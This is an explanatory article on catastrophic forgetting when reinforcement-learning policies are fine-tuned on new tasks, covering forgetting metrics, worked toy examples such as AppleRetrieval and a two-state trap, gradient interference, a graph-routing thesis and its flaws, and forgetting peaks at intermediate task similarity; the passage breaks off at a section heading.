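# Catastrophic forgetting and partial retention when a deep reinforcement-learning policy is fine-tuned on a new task

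## Policies, fine-tuning and the measurement of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a learned skill when a neural network trains on something new. It affects many kinds of networks, including those trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. A network that has learned one video game, or one job for a robot arm, may fail at it after learning another. It may also keep most of the old skill, and occasionally the further training improves it. The outcome may depend on how the two tasks are related, that is, whether they put the network in the same situations and whether the same behaviour is right in those situations. Testing this requires fixed definitions and careful measurement, because researchers use the word "forgetting" for several different quantities.

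### The policy and its training

In a simulated parking task, a car has to back into a marked bay. The state is the car's position, heading and speed at one moment, along with the bay's location. The action is the next control input, a steering angle plus some throttle or brake. The simulator then moves the car to a new state and gives a reward, such as 1 for coming to rest inside the bay and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the return.

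The policy is the rule that picks the actions. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, who train a car of this sort, define it in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) as a probability distribution over the possible actions given the current state, written π(a | s). In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities by passing a description of the state through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to increase the average return.

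Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a new task. Suppose the car can back into a bay at right angles to the lane, and its engineers now want it to park alongside a kerb. They start from the trained weights instead of random ones and train on kerb parking. Under plain fine-tuning, every update aims to improve kerb parking, and nothing in the procedure takes bay parking into account. The network has no second copy of the old skill, so it retains only what the updates happened to leave intact.

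*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) describes two families of methods for updating a policy. Value-based methods estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known example, moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. In the simplest version, the weights θ change by the rule θ ← θ + α · G · ∇log π(a | s), where α is the step size and G is the return that followed the action, so actions with high returns become more likely. Many systems combine the two, with an "actor" network that holds the policy and a "critic" that estimates future reward to guide the actor's updates. Algorithms also differ in how they use data. On-policy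 algorithms learn only from samples that the current policy has just produced, and discard them after each round. Off-policy algorithms store samples in a buffer and keep learning from them after the policy has changed, which matters here because the buffer may still hold data from the original task well after the switch.

### Where the term comes from

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it made no mistakes, then trained it on 17 sums involving two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five trials and to 1% after ten. By the fifteenth trial, it could not answer any of the old sums correctly. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually, and the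 word "catastrophic" marked that contrast. McCloskey and Cohen attributed the forgetting to the single set of weights that all the sums share. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen, so eliminating sharing entirely would be a poor solution.

In the addition experiment, a person chose which sums the network saw. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the policy's own actions determine which states it sees next, and therefore what it can learn from. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that can already pick up and place an object but must now open a drawer first to reach it. Early in fine-tuning, the drawer stays shut, so all the data come from states where the arm can't reach the object. Updates on these data disturb the weights behind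 the picking skill, and the arm gets no experience with the object that would restore it. By the time the drawer opens, the arm has lost the skill. Supervised training on a shuffled dataset avoids this because the network keeps seeing examples of every kind, whatever its outputs.

Wołczyk and colleagues consider only performance on the new task, and they argue that forgetting can harm even that. The problem is worse for someone who also wants the policy to perform the original task, because states that belong only to that task never come up during fine-tuning.

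### How much is lost

If the car parks in the old bay on 90% of attempts before fine-tuning and 27% afterwards, forgetting is the difference, 63 percentage points, and retention is the share that remains, 27/90, or 30%. This definition of forgetting is standard. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as success on a task at the end of training on that task, minus success on it at the end of all training. "Retention" is used more loosely. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) apply it to the raw score after the second task, which for the car would be 27%.

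Percentage points lost and the share of skill retained can also give opposite rankings of two cases. A fall from 90% to 60% is larger in points than a fall from 30% to 5% (30 against 25), but it leaves two thirds of the skill rather than one sixth.

For longer sequences the usual summary is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced for image classifiers. Write R(j, i) for the score on task i after training on tasks 1 to j. With T tasks in all,

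BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σᵢ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)],

where the sum runs over every task but the last. Negative values mean forgetting. With two tasks the formula returns the same subtraction with its sign flipped, −0.63 for the car. Now let the car learn three parking jobs in a row. Success on the first falls from 0.90 to 0.27, success on the second creeps up from 0.80 to 0.84, and the third is the one it has just learned. Backward transfer is (−0.63 + 0.04) / 2, about −0.30, a mild-looking number for a car that can hardly do its first job.

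Other conventions would give different numbers for the same car. The forgetting average in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* divides by all three tasks, including the last, which gives 0.20. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, counts every drop in performance as zero when it averages backward transfer, so only improvements count and the car would score 0.01. "No backward transfer" in a results table can therefore mean either that nothing was lost or that nothing was gained, and the reader has to check which.

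*Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) points out that a score from the end of training misses any forgetting that happened earlier in training. If the car's success had sunk to 5% halfway through fine-tuning and then recovered to 27%, the final figures would be the same. Forgetting also depends on the length of the new training, so forgetting figures are hard to compare when that length isn't reported. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an unprotected network on a sequence of rotated handwritten digits, backward transfer was −0.08 after one pass over each task's data, −0.25 after two passes and −0.40 after five.

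Retention also depends on whether chance performance is subtracted. If a policy with random weights would get the car into the bay on 20% of attempts, training had added 70 points to that, and only 7 of them remain. Retention above chance is therefore 10%, not 30%. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on every task, but they subtract it only when measuring transfer to future tasks, not backward transfer. If the score is a return that can go negative, "30% retained" may mean nothing without a defined zero point, and the return of a random policy is the natural choice.

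### Relearning

A network that scores zero on an old task may still retain some of the skill in its weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the addition network and found a similar collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to an average of 2.8 after five passes over the new sums. When they retrained it on the old sums, three passes raised its accuracy from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

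The quick recovery is only partial evidence that the network had retained the old skill. The retraining set also contained sums involving three, which the network had never seen, and over the first five passes it did about as well on those as on the old sums. Some of the recovery must therefore have come from general practice at addition. The advantage on the old sums was clear and statistically significant only over the first 25 passes. The network did show savings, meaning time gained in relearning, but they were smaller than the speed of recovery suggests. French's 1999 review adds that later work found cases of more thorough forgetting.

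Which training method appears to forget less can even depend on whether forgetting is measured by final score or relearning speed. Ashley and colleagues used four optimisers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes, to train small networks to tell apart two classes of image, then two other classes, then the first pair again. On handwritten digits, RMSProp preserved by far the most accuracy on the first pair, but plain stochastic gradient descent showed the greatest gain in speed on relearning it. On pictures of clothing, accuracy on the first pair fell below 0.1% with every optimiser, but the optimisers still differed in relearning speed. They recommend that supervised-learning studies report both measures. Their reinforcement-learning tests only estimated the value of states under a fixed policy, so they provided neither measure.

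### How far behaviour has moved

Success rates do not measure how much the policy itself has changed. Researchers mostly measure this with the KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q over the same actions is Σ p(a) · log[p(a) / q(a)]. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to actions that are likely under p. Suppose that in some state the original policy steered left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning it steers each way with probability 0.5. With the original policy as p and the fine-tuned policy as q, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so researchers need to state which direction they used.

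A measure computed at each state has to be averaged to describe the whole policy, and what the average shows depends on which states are included. Averaging over states from the original task shows directly whether the policy has kept its old behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) instead averages the divergence between the fine-tuned and original models over the new task, and reports that this average reliably predicts how much the model forgets, both in large language models and in a small test network. If this result holds widely, it is useful because the measurement requires no data from the original task.

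### Overlap between tasks

The visitation distribution of a task is how often a policy visits each state while performing it. A simple measure of the state overlap between two tasks adds up the smaller of their two probabilities for each state, Σₛ min(p(s), q(s)). The overlap is 0 when the tasks share no states and 1 when their distributions are identical. A small example divides the car park into four regions and uses invented figures for a car that shuffles back and forth a lot at the kerb.

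| Where the car is | Original task | New task | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lane | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Turning area | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Edge of the space | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Inside the space | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The overlap is 0.60. It would be different if the states were divided into eight regions. It would also be different if measured with the policy from the start of fine-tuning instead of the end, because the states the car visits depend on the policy as well as the task. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the car almost never returns to exactly the same state, and whoever measures the overlap has to decide how close two states must be to count as the same.

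The field has no standard measure of this, or of task similarity in general. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) surveys many competing metrics. Some compare rewards, some compare how actions lead from state to state, and others measure how much a policy from one task helps in the other. Graham doubts that a single comprehensive number will be easy to find, and compares the problem to ranking vehicles by similarity. A sports car is closer to a saloon in what people use it for, but closer to a pickup truck in power. Forgetting has no standard measure either. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that most existing measures suit only one setting, and that neighbouring fields have each developed their own assumptions and terms.

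"Overlap" between tasks can refer to shared states, similar observations or shared features. Two tasks share a state when the same physical situation occurs in both. They have similar observations when the inputs to the network look alike, which can happen in different situations if a camera misses what distinguishes them. They share features when the network's inner layers respond to both inputs in nearly the same way, whatever the inputs look like. Adding the angle of the bay to the car's state reduces the state overlap between the right-angled task and the kerb task from 0.60 to 0, because they no longer have any state in common. But only one number in the input has changed, so the network may well go on treating the two situations as one. Interference, where training on one state changes behaviour in another because both use the same weights, depends on the features.

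Whether this overlap does harm depends on the actions each task requires. If both tasks require the same slow left turn in the turning area, practice at the kerb also helps with the old bay. If they require opposite turns, a policy that cannot distinguish the tasks has to get one of them wrong. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato give the network a task label with each example because the same input may need different answers in different tasks. French's 1993 workshop summary in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* had already reported that forgetting was worst when strong overlap in the hidden layer coincided with a large output error.

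More recent evidence for that combination comes from robots. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on ten tabletop tasks in sequence, mixing in some stored data from earlier tasks. Of 80 pairings of an old task with a newer one, the worst five reduced success on the old task by 20% on average, while the other 75 produced an average gain of 0.1%. In one bad pairing, the policy learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, then learned to put the bowl on a plate, and afterwards reached for the bowl when it should have taken the cheese. The network represented the two tasks with similar features, but they required different movements.

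To test the explanation, Du and colleagues looked for new data that resembled old data in those features but called for actions the existing policy would not have predicted. They then looked for the old data nearest to that new data. Excluding the top 10% of these old examples from the stored set, while keeping the set the same size, made forgetting more than 4.5 times worse. This strongly supports the idea that conflict is important where old and new data overlap, although the test removes similarity and disagreement together and so does not show how much each contributes. The robots also learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so their mistakes did not affect what data came next.

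## A two-parameter policy in a one-dimensional gridworld

A deep network has too many weights for anyone to trace by hand how an update for one task changes behaviour in another, but this is possible for a policy with one or two weights. Wołczyk and colleagues describe two such policies in an appendix to their 2024 paper on fine-tuning. In both, training in one situation damages behaviour in another that the agent (whatever the policy controls) rarely or never visits during that training.

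### The apple and the walk home

The first example, AppleRetrieval, takes place on a line of squares. In phase 1, the agent starts at home, on square 0, and must walk right to an apple on square M. In phase 2, it must walk back. The reward is +1 for each step in the correct direction and −1 for each step in the wrong direction. The episode ends when the agent gets home with the apple, or after 100 steps. The agent observes only a single number, not its position. The number is −c in phase 1 and c in phase 2, where c is a constant that the experimenters choose. This is enough to play perfectly, because the correct move is the same on every square within a phase.

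The probability of stepping right is σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation and w and b are the two weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, for example 0 into 50%, 2.94 into 95% and −2.94 into 5%. The logit, w·o + b, equals −cw + b in phase 1 and cw + b in phase 2. A good policy has a high logit in phase 1 and a low logit in phase 2. For any positive c, a large negative w with b = 0 achieves both, so a lack of capacity can't explain any forgetting in this game.

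Wołczyk and colleagues used REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, to train the policy on phase 2 alone and then fine-tune it on the whole game. Phase 2, the walk home, is the original task, and the agent doesn't practice it during fine-tuning until it has reached the apple.

### What a phase 1 update does to phase 2

The effect of an update follows from a few lines of algebra. If p is the probability of stepping right, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to (w, b) is (1 − p)·(o, 1) after a step to the right and −p·(o, 1) after a step to the left. Both lie on the same line. Every update from phase 1, where o = −c, therefore changes the weights by some multiple η of (−c, 1), whatever the reward was. The logits change as follows:

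- phase 1: −c·(−cη) + η = η(1 + c²)
- phase 2: c·(−cη) + η = η(1 − c²)

If d stands for the change in the phase 1 logit, the phase 2 logit changes by d(1 − c²)/(1 + c²).

The rewards in phase 1 favour stepping right, so d is positive on average. The phase 2 logit should stay low, so any increase harms performance in that phase. With c = 0.5, the logit rises by 0.6d, and the agent becomes more likely to walk the wrong way after picking up the apple. With c = 1, it doesn't change. With c = 2, it falls by 0.6d, so learning to walk right in phase 1 makes the agent more likely to walk left in phase 2.

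The total damage also depends on how far the phase 1 logit has to travel, which pre-training determines. Suppose pre-training starts from w = b = 0 and stops once the agent steps left in phase 2 with probability 95%. Fine-tuning then uses phase 1 data alone until the agent steps right in phase 1 with probability 95%. The algebra gives these results:

| c | Phase 2 change per unit of phase 1 change | Steps right in phase 1, before fine-tuning | Steps left in phase 2, before | Steps left in phase 2, after |
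|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 7% | 95% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 15% | 95% | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 85% | 95% | 97% |

The 53% in the second row is almost no skill at returning home. An agent that steps left 53% of the time drifts home at about 0.06 squares per step. From an apple 30 squares away, it would need roughly 500 steps, compared with about 33 before fine-tuning, and an episode lasts only 100.

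In experiments with the apple at M = 30, Wołczyk and colleagues likewise found that smaller values of c led to more forgetting and a lower success rate on the whole game. Their explanation is that a small c encourages the pre-trained policy to rely on b, which affects both phases equally, rather than on w, which affects them in opposite directions. The way the weights changed early in fine-tuning supported this explanation.

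The exchange rate between the phases depends only on c, but the values of w and b determine the policy's initial probability of stepping right in phase 1. Take c = 0.5 and two policies that both step left in phase 2 with probability 95%, one with w = −5.89 and b = 0, the other with w = 0 and b = −2.94. The first already steps right in phase 1 with probability 95%, so it has almost nothing to learn there and will forget little of phase 2. The second steps right in phase 1 with probability 5%, and raising that to 95% lowers its probability of stepping left in phase 2 from 95% to 36%.

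### The distance to the apple

The table assumes that no phase 2 data arrive during fine-tuning. In the game they arrive as soon as the agent reaches the apple, and the rewards then push the phase 2 logit back down. How long the agent takes to reach the apple depends heavily on M. An agent that steps left or right with equal probability will reach a square 10 steps away in about 32% of 100-step episodes, but one 30 steps away in only about 0.3% (assuming it can also move left of home). Wołczyk and colleagues found that forgetting and overall performance both got worse as M increased, which they attribute to the falling chance of reaching phase 2 early in training.

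Even when the agent reaches phase 2, recovering its performance there makes phase 1 worse if c is below 1. A change in either logit moves the other by the same proportion, so at c = 0.5 each unit by which practice lowers the phase 2 logit also lowers the phase 1 logit by 0.6. The agent then reaches the apple less often and collects less phase 2 data. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) study this link between learning and data more generally and show that it can hold an agent on a series of performance plateaus, learning one thing at a time even when learning several in parallel would be better.

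### A trap with one parameter

Much of the damage in AppleRetrieval comes from missing data. In the appendix's other example, the policy loses its skill even though every update follows the exact gradient of the expected return.

There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and one parameter, θ. From s₀, the agent moves to s₁ with probability θ and receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it stays where it is and receives r₀. From s₁, it stays with probability f, which depends on θ, and receives 1. Otherwise it drops back to s₀ and receives r₁. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 on every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The expected return from s₀ is

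v₀(θ) = [1/(1 − γ)] × [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − γf) + γθr₁(1 − f)] / [1 − γf + γθ].

In the first version, r₀ = 0, r₁ = −1 and f = 2|θ − 0.5|. The probability of staying in s₁ is therefore 1 at θ = 0, falls to 0 at θ = 0.5 and rises to 1 at θ = 1. The original policy has θ = 0 and was trained only in s₁, where it stays forever and earns the full 10. Fine-tuning starts the agent in s₀. With θ = 0, it never leaves s₀ and earns nothing.

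For θ up to 0.5, the formula simplifies to 10θ(1 − 1.8θ)/(0.1 + 2.7θ). This rises from 0 to a peak of 2.22 at θ = 1/9, or about 0.11, then sinks to 0.34 at θ = 0.5. Beyond that point the return climbs all the way to 10 at θ = 1. Training that follows the slope upwards from θ = 0 stops at the small peak and never finds the large one. (The appendix's running text swaps the formulas for f between this version and the next. The figure captions have them the right way round, and they reproduce the stated values.)

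At θ = 1/9, the probability of staying in s₁ has dropped from 1 to 0.78. The agent now leaves s₁ every four or five steps and receives a penalty each time, so its expected return from s₁ has fallen from 10 to 3.33, a third of its original performance.

Training stops there because the gradient weights each state by how often the agent visits it. With discounting, an episode counts as ten steps in total. At θ = 0, the agent spends all ten in s₀, where moving is worth 10 more than staying, so the slope of the return is 10 × 10 = 100 and s₁ contributes nothing. At θ = 1/9, the agent spends 7.5 steps in s₀, where moving is worth 2 more than staying, which adds 7.5 × 2 = 15 to the slope. It spends the other 2.5 in s₁, where staying is worth 3 more than leaving. Any increase in θ lowers the probability of staying in s₁ by twice as much, so s₁ subtracts 2.5 × 3 × 2 = 15. The slope is therefore zero,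 and the probability of staying in s₁ stops falling but does not recover.

The second version sets r₀ = 0.99 and r₁ = 0, so waiting in s₀ gives almost as much reward as being in s₁. The staying probability f falls gradually from 1 to 0.95 as θ goes from 0 to 0.975, then rises steeply back to 1. The best policy is θ = 1, with a return of 10. If an error of 0.05 puts the starting point at θ = 0.95, training moves the policy away from the optimum to θ = 0.08, with a return of 9.93. The agent has lost less than 1% of its return, but it now almost never moves to s₁, which it used to do every time. Wołczyk and colleagues call the first version a state coverage gap and the second an imperfect cloning gap, and they report one or the other in NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a four-stage robot task.

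### Interference as an inner product

Both examples follow a general rule. When training changes the policy's output in state s by a small step, the output in another state s′ changes by approximately

step size × [∇f(s′) · ∇f(s)] × training signal in s,

where f now stands for the network's output and ∇f for its gradient with respect to the weights. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive this relation for both policy and value networks in deep reinforcement learning. They call the resulting changes churn, and cite a striking measurement of its size. In a common value-based algorithm, a single ordinary update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer.

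In AppleRetrieval, the gradients of the two logits are (−c, 1) and (c, 1), and their inner product is 1 − c². The exchange rate is this product divided by 1 + c², the inner product of the phase 1 gradient with itself. In the first two-state example, the gradient of θ is 1 and the gradient of f is −2 when θ is below 0.5, so the product is −2 and training in s₀ worsens behaviour in s₁. Above 0.5, the product is +2, so training in s₀ also improves behaviour in s₁.

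The state overlap between the phases of AppleRetrieval is zero for every value of c, because the agent is never in both phases at once. Yet in the worked table, the probability of the correct step in phase 2 ends anywhere from 12% to 97%, so low state overlap doesn't guarantee retention. It can even worsen forgetting, because the agent gets no data from the old states to correct the drift. A zero inner product, by contrast, protects the old behaviour against small updates. A policy stored as a lookup table, with a separate weight for every state, has a zero inner product between any two different states, but it doesn't generalise.

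The sign of the inner product between outputs doesn't by itself show whether a change is harmful. If phase 2 also required walking right, c = 0.5 would help the agent and c = 2 would hurt it. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) accounts for what the task requires by using gradients of the loss, the error that training reduces. The paper calls it transfer when the inner product of two examples' gradients is positive, meaning that learning one improves the other, and interference when the product is negative, meaning that learning one undoes the other.

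This suggests preventing the damage by making each update orthogonal to the old task's stored gradient. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that such an update causes no forgetting of that task to first order, meaning for small enough steps. In AppleRetrieval, the weights would move along (−1, c) instead of (−c, 1). The phase 1 logit still rises by 2c per unit, while the phase 2 logit changes by −c + c = 0. Because the logits are linear in the weights, the phase 2 logit stays unchanged for steps of any size. The method requires the phase 2 gradient to have been stored.

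The inner product should be taken with the update that training makes, which isn't always the plain gradient. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's gradient. On phase 1 data, it would move the weights along (−1, 1) whatever the value of c. The exchange rate then becomes (1 − c)/(1 + c), which at c = 0.5 is 0.33 instead of 0.6.

### Where the toy stops being a guide

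The gradient of a logit in AppleRetrieval is (o, 1), which doesn't depend on the weights. The inner products of these gradients determine how much an update at one state changes the logit at another, so this effect can be calculated before training and stays the same throughout. In a deep network, the gradient at each state depends on the current weights, so the inner products change as the network learns. Two states that barely affect each other at the start of fine-tuning may interfere badly later. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, prove that for value networks the inner products stay constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Real networks are finite, and most learn features, meaning their inner layers change how they represent the input.

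Feature learning strongly affects forgetting, at least in image classification. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of tasks while varying a setting that controls how much the features change, from almost not at all (near 0) to fully (1). As the setting increased, forgetting stayed low up to a certain point and then rose sharply. On a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best final performance came at a setting of about 0.1. Making the network wider reduced forgetting only when it also reduced feature learning. Earlier theories of forgetting that assume fixed features, as in a linear model, don't apply to networks above the point where forgetting rises. These experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show how feature learning interacts with a policy that generates its own data.

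The role of c doesn't carry over simply either. Making the two observations more different protects the old skill in AppleRetrieval, but in the simulated robot tasks of Wołczyk and colleagues, larger shifts between old and new observations made forgetting worse. The apple game requires opposite actions in its two phases, whereas the shifted robot tasks were otherwise copies of the originals. A deep network also has a separate inner product for every pair of states, so the same update can worsen the policy in some old states and improve it in others. Wołczyk and colleagues consider this kind of weight-by-weight analysis infeasible for deep networks, so finding out how forgetting changes as two tasks become less alike requires experiments.

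## Route finding on gradually altered graphs

Emma Graham altered a task in small steps and tested how much of the original skill survived each alteration. The study is a master's thesis, submitted at University College London in September 2023 and online since August 2026. An agent learns a route through a graph (a network of junctions joined by paths), trains on an altered version, and then tries the original again. The agent stores what it learns in a table instead of a neural network, so there are no shared weights to cause interference, and it can forget only by overwriting table entries.

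### How the graphs change

The graphs come from Voronoi diagrams, which divide the plane into regions around a set of points, or sites. Each region contains everything closer to its site than to any other. The borders between regions are the paths, and the corners where borders meet are the junctions. Graham fixed 112 sites on two concentric rings and placed 3, 5 or 15 more at random in the middle, producing graphs of three sizes. The agent starts at the westernmost junction and has to reach the easternmost in as few steps as possible. A good route follows the rim to one of a few entrances and then cuts through the middle.

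Graham altered each graph by moving the middle sites and leaving the sites on the rim fixed. Each middle site's new position is cos(90° × v) times its old position plus sin(90° × v) times a second random position, with v rising from 0.025 to 0.25 in ten steps. A v of 1 would completely replace the old middle layout, but at v = 0.25 the old position has a weight of 0.92 and the second position 0.38, so even the most altered middle still resembles the original.

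For each size, Graham ran 100 trials with all ten alterations. The agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original graph and another 2,500 on an altered one, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. Graham recorded how many steps the agent needed on the original graph before and after the second round of training, and measured forgetting as the absolute difference.

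Graham measured how far two graphs differ by averaging their Wasserstein and Hausdorff distances. The Wasserstein distance measures how much the areas of the regions in one diagram would have to change to match those in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any junction to the nearest junction in the other graph. The most direct measure would be the number of junctions and paths to add, remove or swap to turn one graph into the other, but this takes too long to compute for large graphs.

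### Forgetting by overwriting

The table holds an estimate of the return from taking each exit at each junction. Every time the agent takes an exit, Q-learning moves that exit's estimate a tenth of the way towards a new target and leaves all the others unchanged.

Suppose the left exit at one junction in the original graph leads to the goal in five steps and the right exit in seven. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the agent prefers left. In the altered graph, the left exit takes ten steps and is worth 0.39. After the agent has taken it six times, its learned value has dropped just below 0.53, so the agent prefers the longer route through the right exit when it returns to the original graph.

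A junction counts as the same in both graphs if the same three sites surround it. If the altered graph lacks a junction, the agent never visits it while training on that graph, so the junction's entries keep their old values. The agent can therefore forget only at junctions that occur in both graphs but have different best exits. An agent that had fully learned the first graph should forget nothing after training on an identical graph or on one with no junctions in common, so any forgetting should occur between these two extremes.

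### What Graham found

The number of steps needed on the original graph changed by up to about 7,000. For the two smaller graph sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar graphs, fell to about half that level for slightly less similar ones, and rose again as the graphs became more different. This rise came at a different distance for each size. For the largest size, forgetting was roughly even across the range.

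Graham found no statistically significant evidence that similarity has an effect of its own, and suggested that its effect depends on how complex the task is. But the thesis names no statistical test and gives no p-value. The data are too noisy to show whether an effect exists, so they are weak evidence against one.

The high forgetting figures for the most similar graphs are suspicious, because the agent has least to overwrite there. One possible explanation is that forgetting is measured as an absolute difference in path length, which also counts improvement and chance variation. If the agent took 3,000 steps before the second round of training and 500 afterwards, the improvement would count as 2,500 steps of forgetting. If the path lengths before and after were independent draws from the same exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 steps, the average absolute difference would also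 be 1,000 steps, even though the second round had no effect.

Chance variation was probably large, because the agent chose its exits partly at random during the test. Graham did this to stop it from circling endlessly. The probability of each exit was proportional to e^(Q/0.1), where Q is that exit's entry in the table. This favours better exits, but the values shrink with distance from the goal, and so do the gaps between them. If one exit leads a step closer to the goal and the other two lead a step further away, an agent with perfectly learned values would choose correctly 77% of the time at one step from the goal, 63% at five steps and 39% at twenty, compared with 33% by chance. The inner ring has 100 sites, so a walk halfway round it takes about 50 steps. An agent that starts at the far side would move almost at random at first, whatever it had learned.

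Most pairs of graphs fell in the middle of the similarity range, with few at either end, where the averages were highest. In a group of ten, a single difference of 7,000 steps adds 700 to the average. The largest graphs had no pairs as similar as the most similar pairs of smaller graphs, and none as different as the most different pairs.

Finally, both parts of the distance depend on shape, but the number of steps depends only on the connections between junctions. If the middle sites shift without changing any connection, the distance increases even though the agent's task stays the same. A small shift can also reconnect the paths and close a shortcut. Two altered graphs at the same distance from the original may therefore require very different amounts of relearning.

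A more reliable version of the experiment would record whether each route became longer or shorter, test each agent many times, and include agents that train for a second round on the unaltered graph. Those agents would show how much of the measured forgetting is noise. The experiment would also need larger alterations, since Graham's most different graphs still share the whole rim and much of the middle.

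### A peak at intermediate similarity

Experiments in supervised learning have produced clearer results, and in several of them forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, reached this conclusion from two results on CIFAR-10 photographs that seemed to conflict, because similarity to the new task reduced forgetting in the first and increased it in the second. In the first, a network that could tell two kinds of object apart forgot less after training on two other objects than after training on two animals. In the second, a network learned two objects and two animals together, then trained on two new objects. Its performance fell more on the old objects than on the animals.

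Their explanation is that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. The first network had not been trained to separate animals from objects, so its features for the two overlapped and the animals were moderately similar to what it had learned. The second had learned to separate them, so training on objects had little effect on its animal classes.

To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on two classes plus a third class of assorted other images, which encouraged it to represent unfamiliar images differently. They made second tasks by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar one, in proportions from all old to all new. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

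They also explain this with a simple model in which only the last layer of the network changes. As in the apple game, the shift in an old output depends on the overlap between old and new features and on the error signal from the new data. The overlap is close to zero when the tasks are very different, and the error is close to zero when they are nearly identical, because the network already gives the right answers. Tasks in between can have enough of both to cause forgetting.

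### Two linear tasks at an angle

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) derive the peak exactly for linear regression in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* The simplest case has two weights and two tasks, and each task fixes only one combination of the weights. The weights that solve a task perfectly therefore form a line in the plane. The two lines cross at an angle θ, and the point where they cross solves both tasks. Gradient descent on a task moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's line.

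1. After training on task 1, the weights are on the first line, at some distance r from the crossing point.
2. Training on task 2 moves them straight to the second line, a distance of r sin θ.
3. Only the part of this movement at right angles to the first line affects task 1. That part is r sin θ cos θ.
4. With inputs of length 1, the squared error on task 1 rises from zero to r² cos²θ sin²θ.

The sine gives the distance the weights have to move, and the cosine gives the share of that movement that affects the old task. At small angles the weights hardly move. At angles near 90° they move a long way, but in a direction that barely affects task 1. With r = 1, forgetting reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 45°. (Evron and colleagues average the error over both tasks, which halves these figures.)

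If training alternates between the two tasks and ends with task 2, the error on task 1 after k total rounds is (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ. This error is largest when sin²θ = 1/k. After ten rounds, five on each task, it peaks at θ ≈ 18°.

| Angle between tasks | Forgetting after one round each | After five rounds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 18° | 0.086 | 0.039 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.019 |
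| 45° | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 60° | 0.188 | 0.000 |
| 80° | 0.029 | 0.000 |

Repetition lowers the peak and moves it towards similar tasks, but doesn't remove it. Each round brings the weights closer to the crossing point, though very slowly at small angles.

One setting of the weights solves both tasks in this model, so the tasks never conflict and all the forgetting comes from sharing weights. In Graham's table, forgetting can come only from shared junctions where the two graphs require different values. Under either mechanism, there is no forgetting when the tasks are identical or have nothing in common, so a peak at intermediate similarity could come from either.

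### Reusing hidden units

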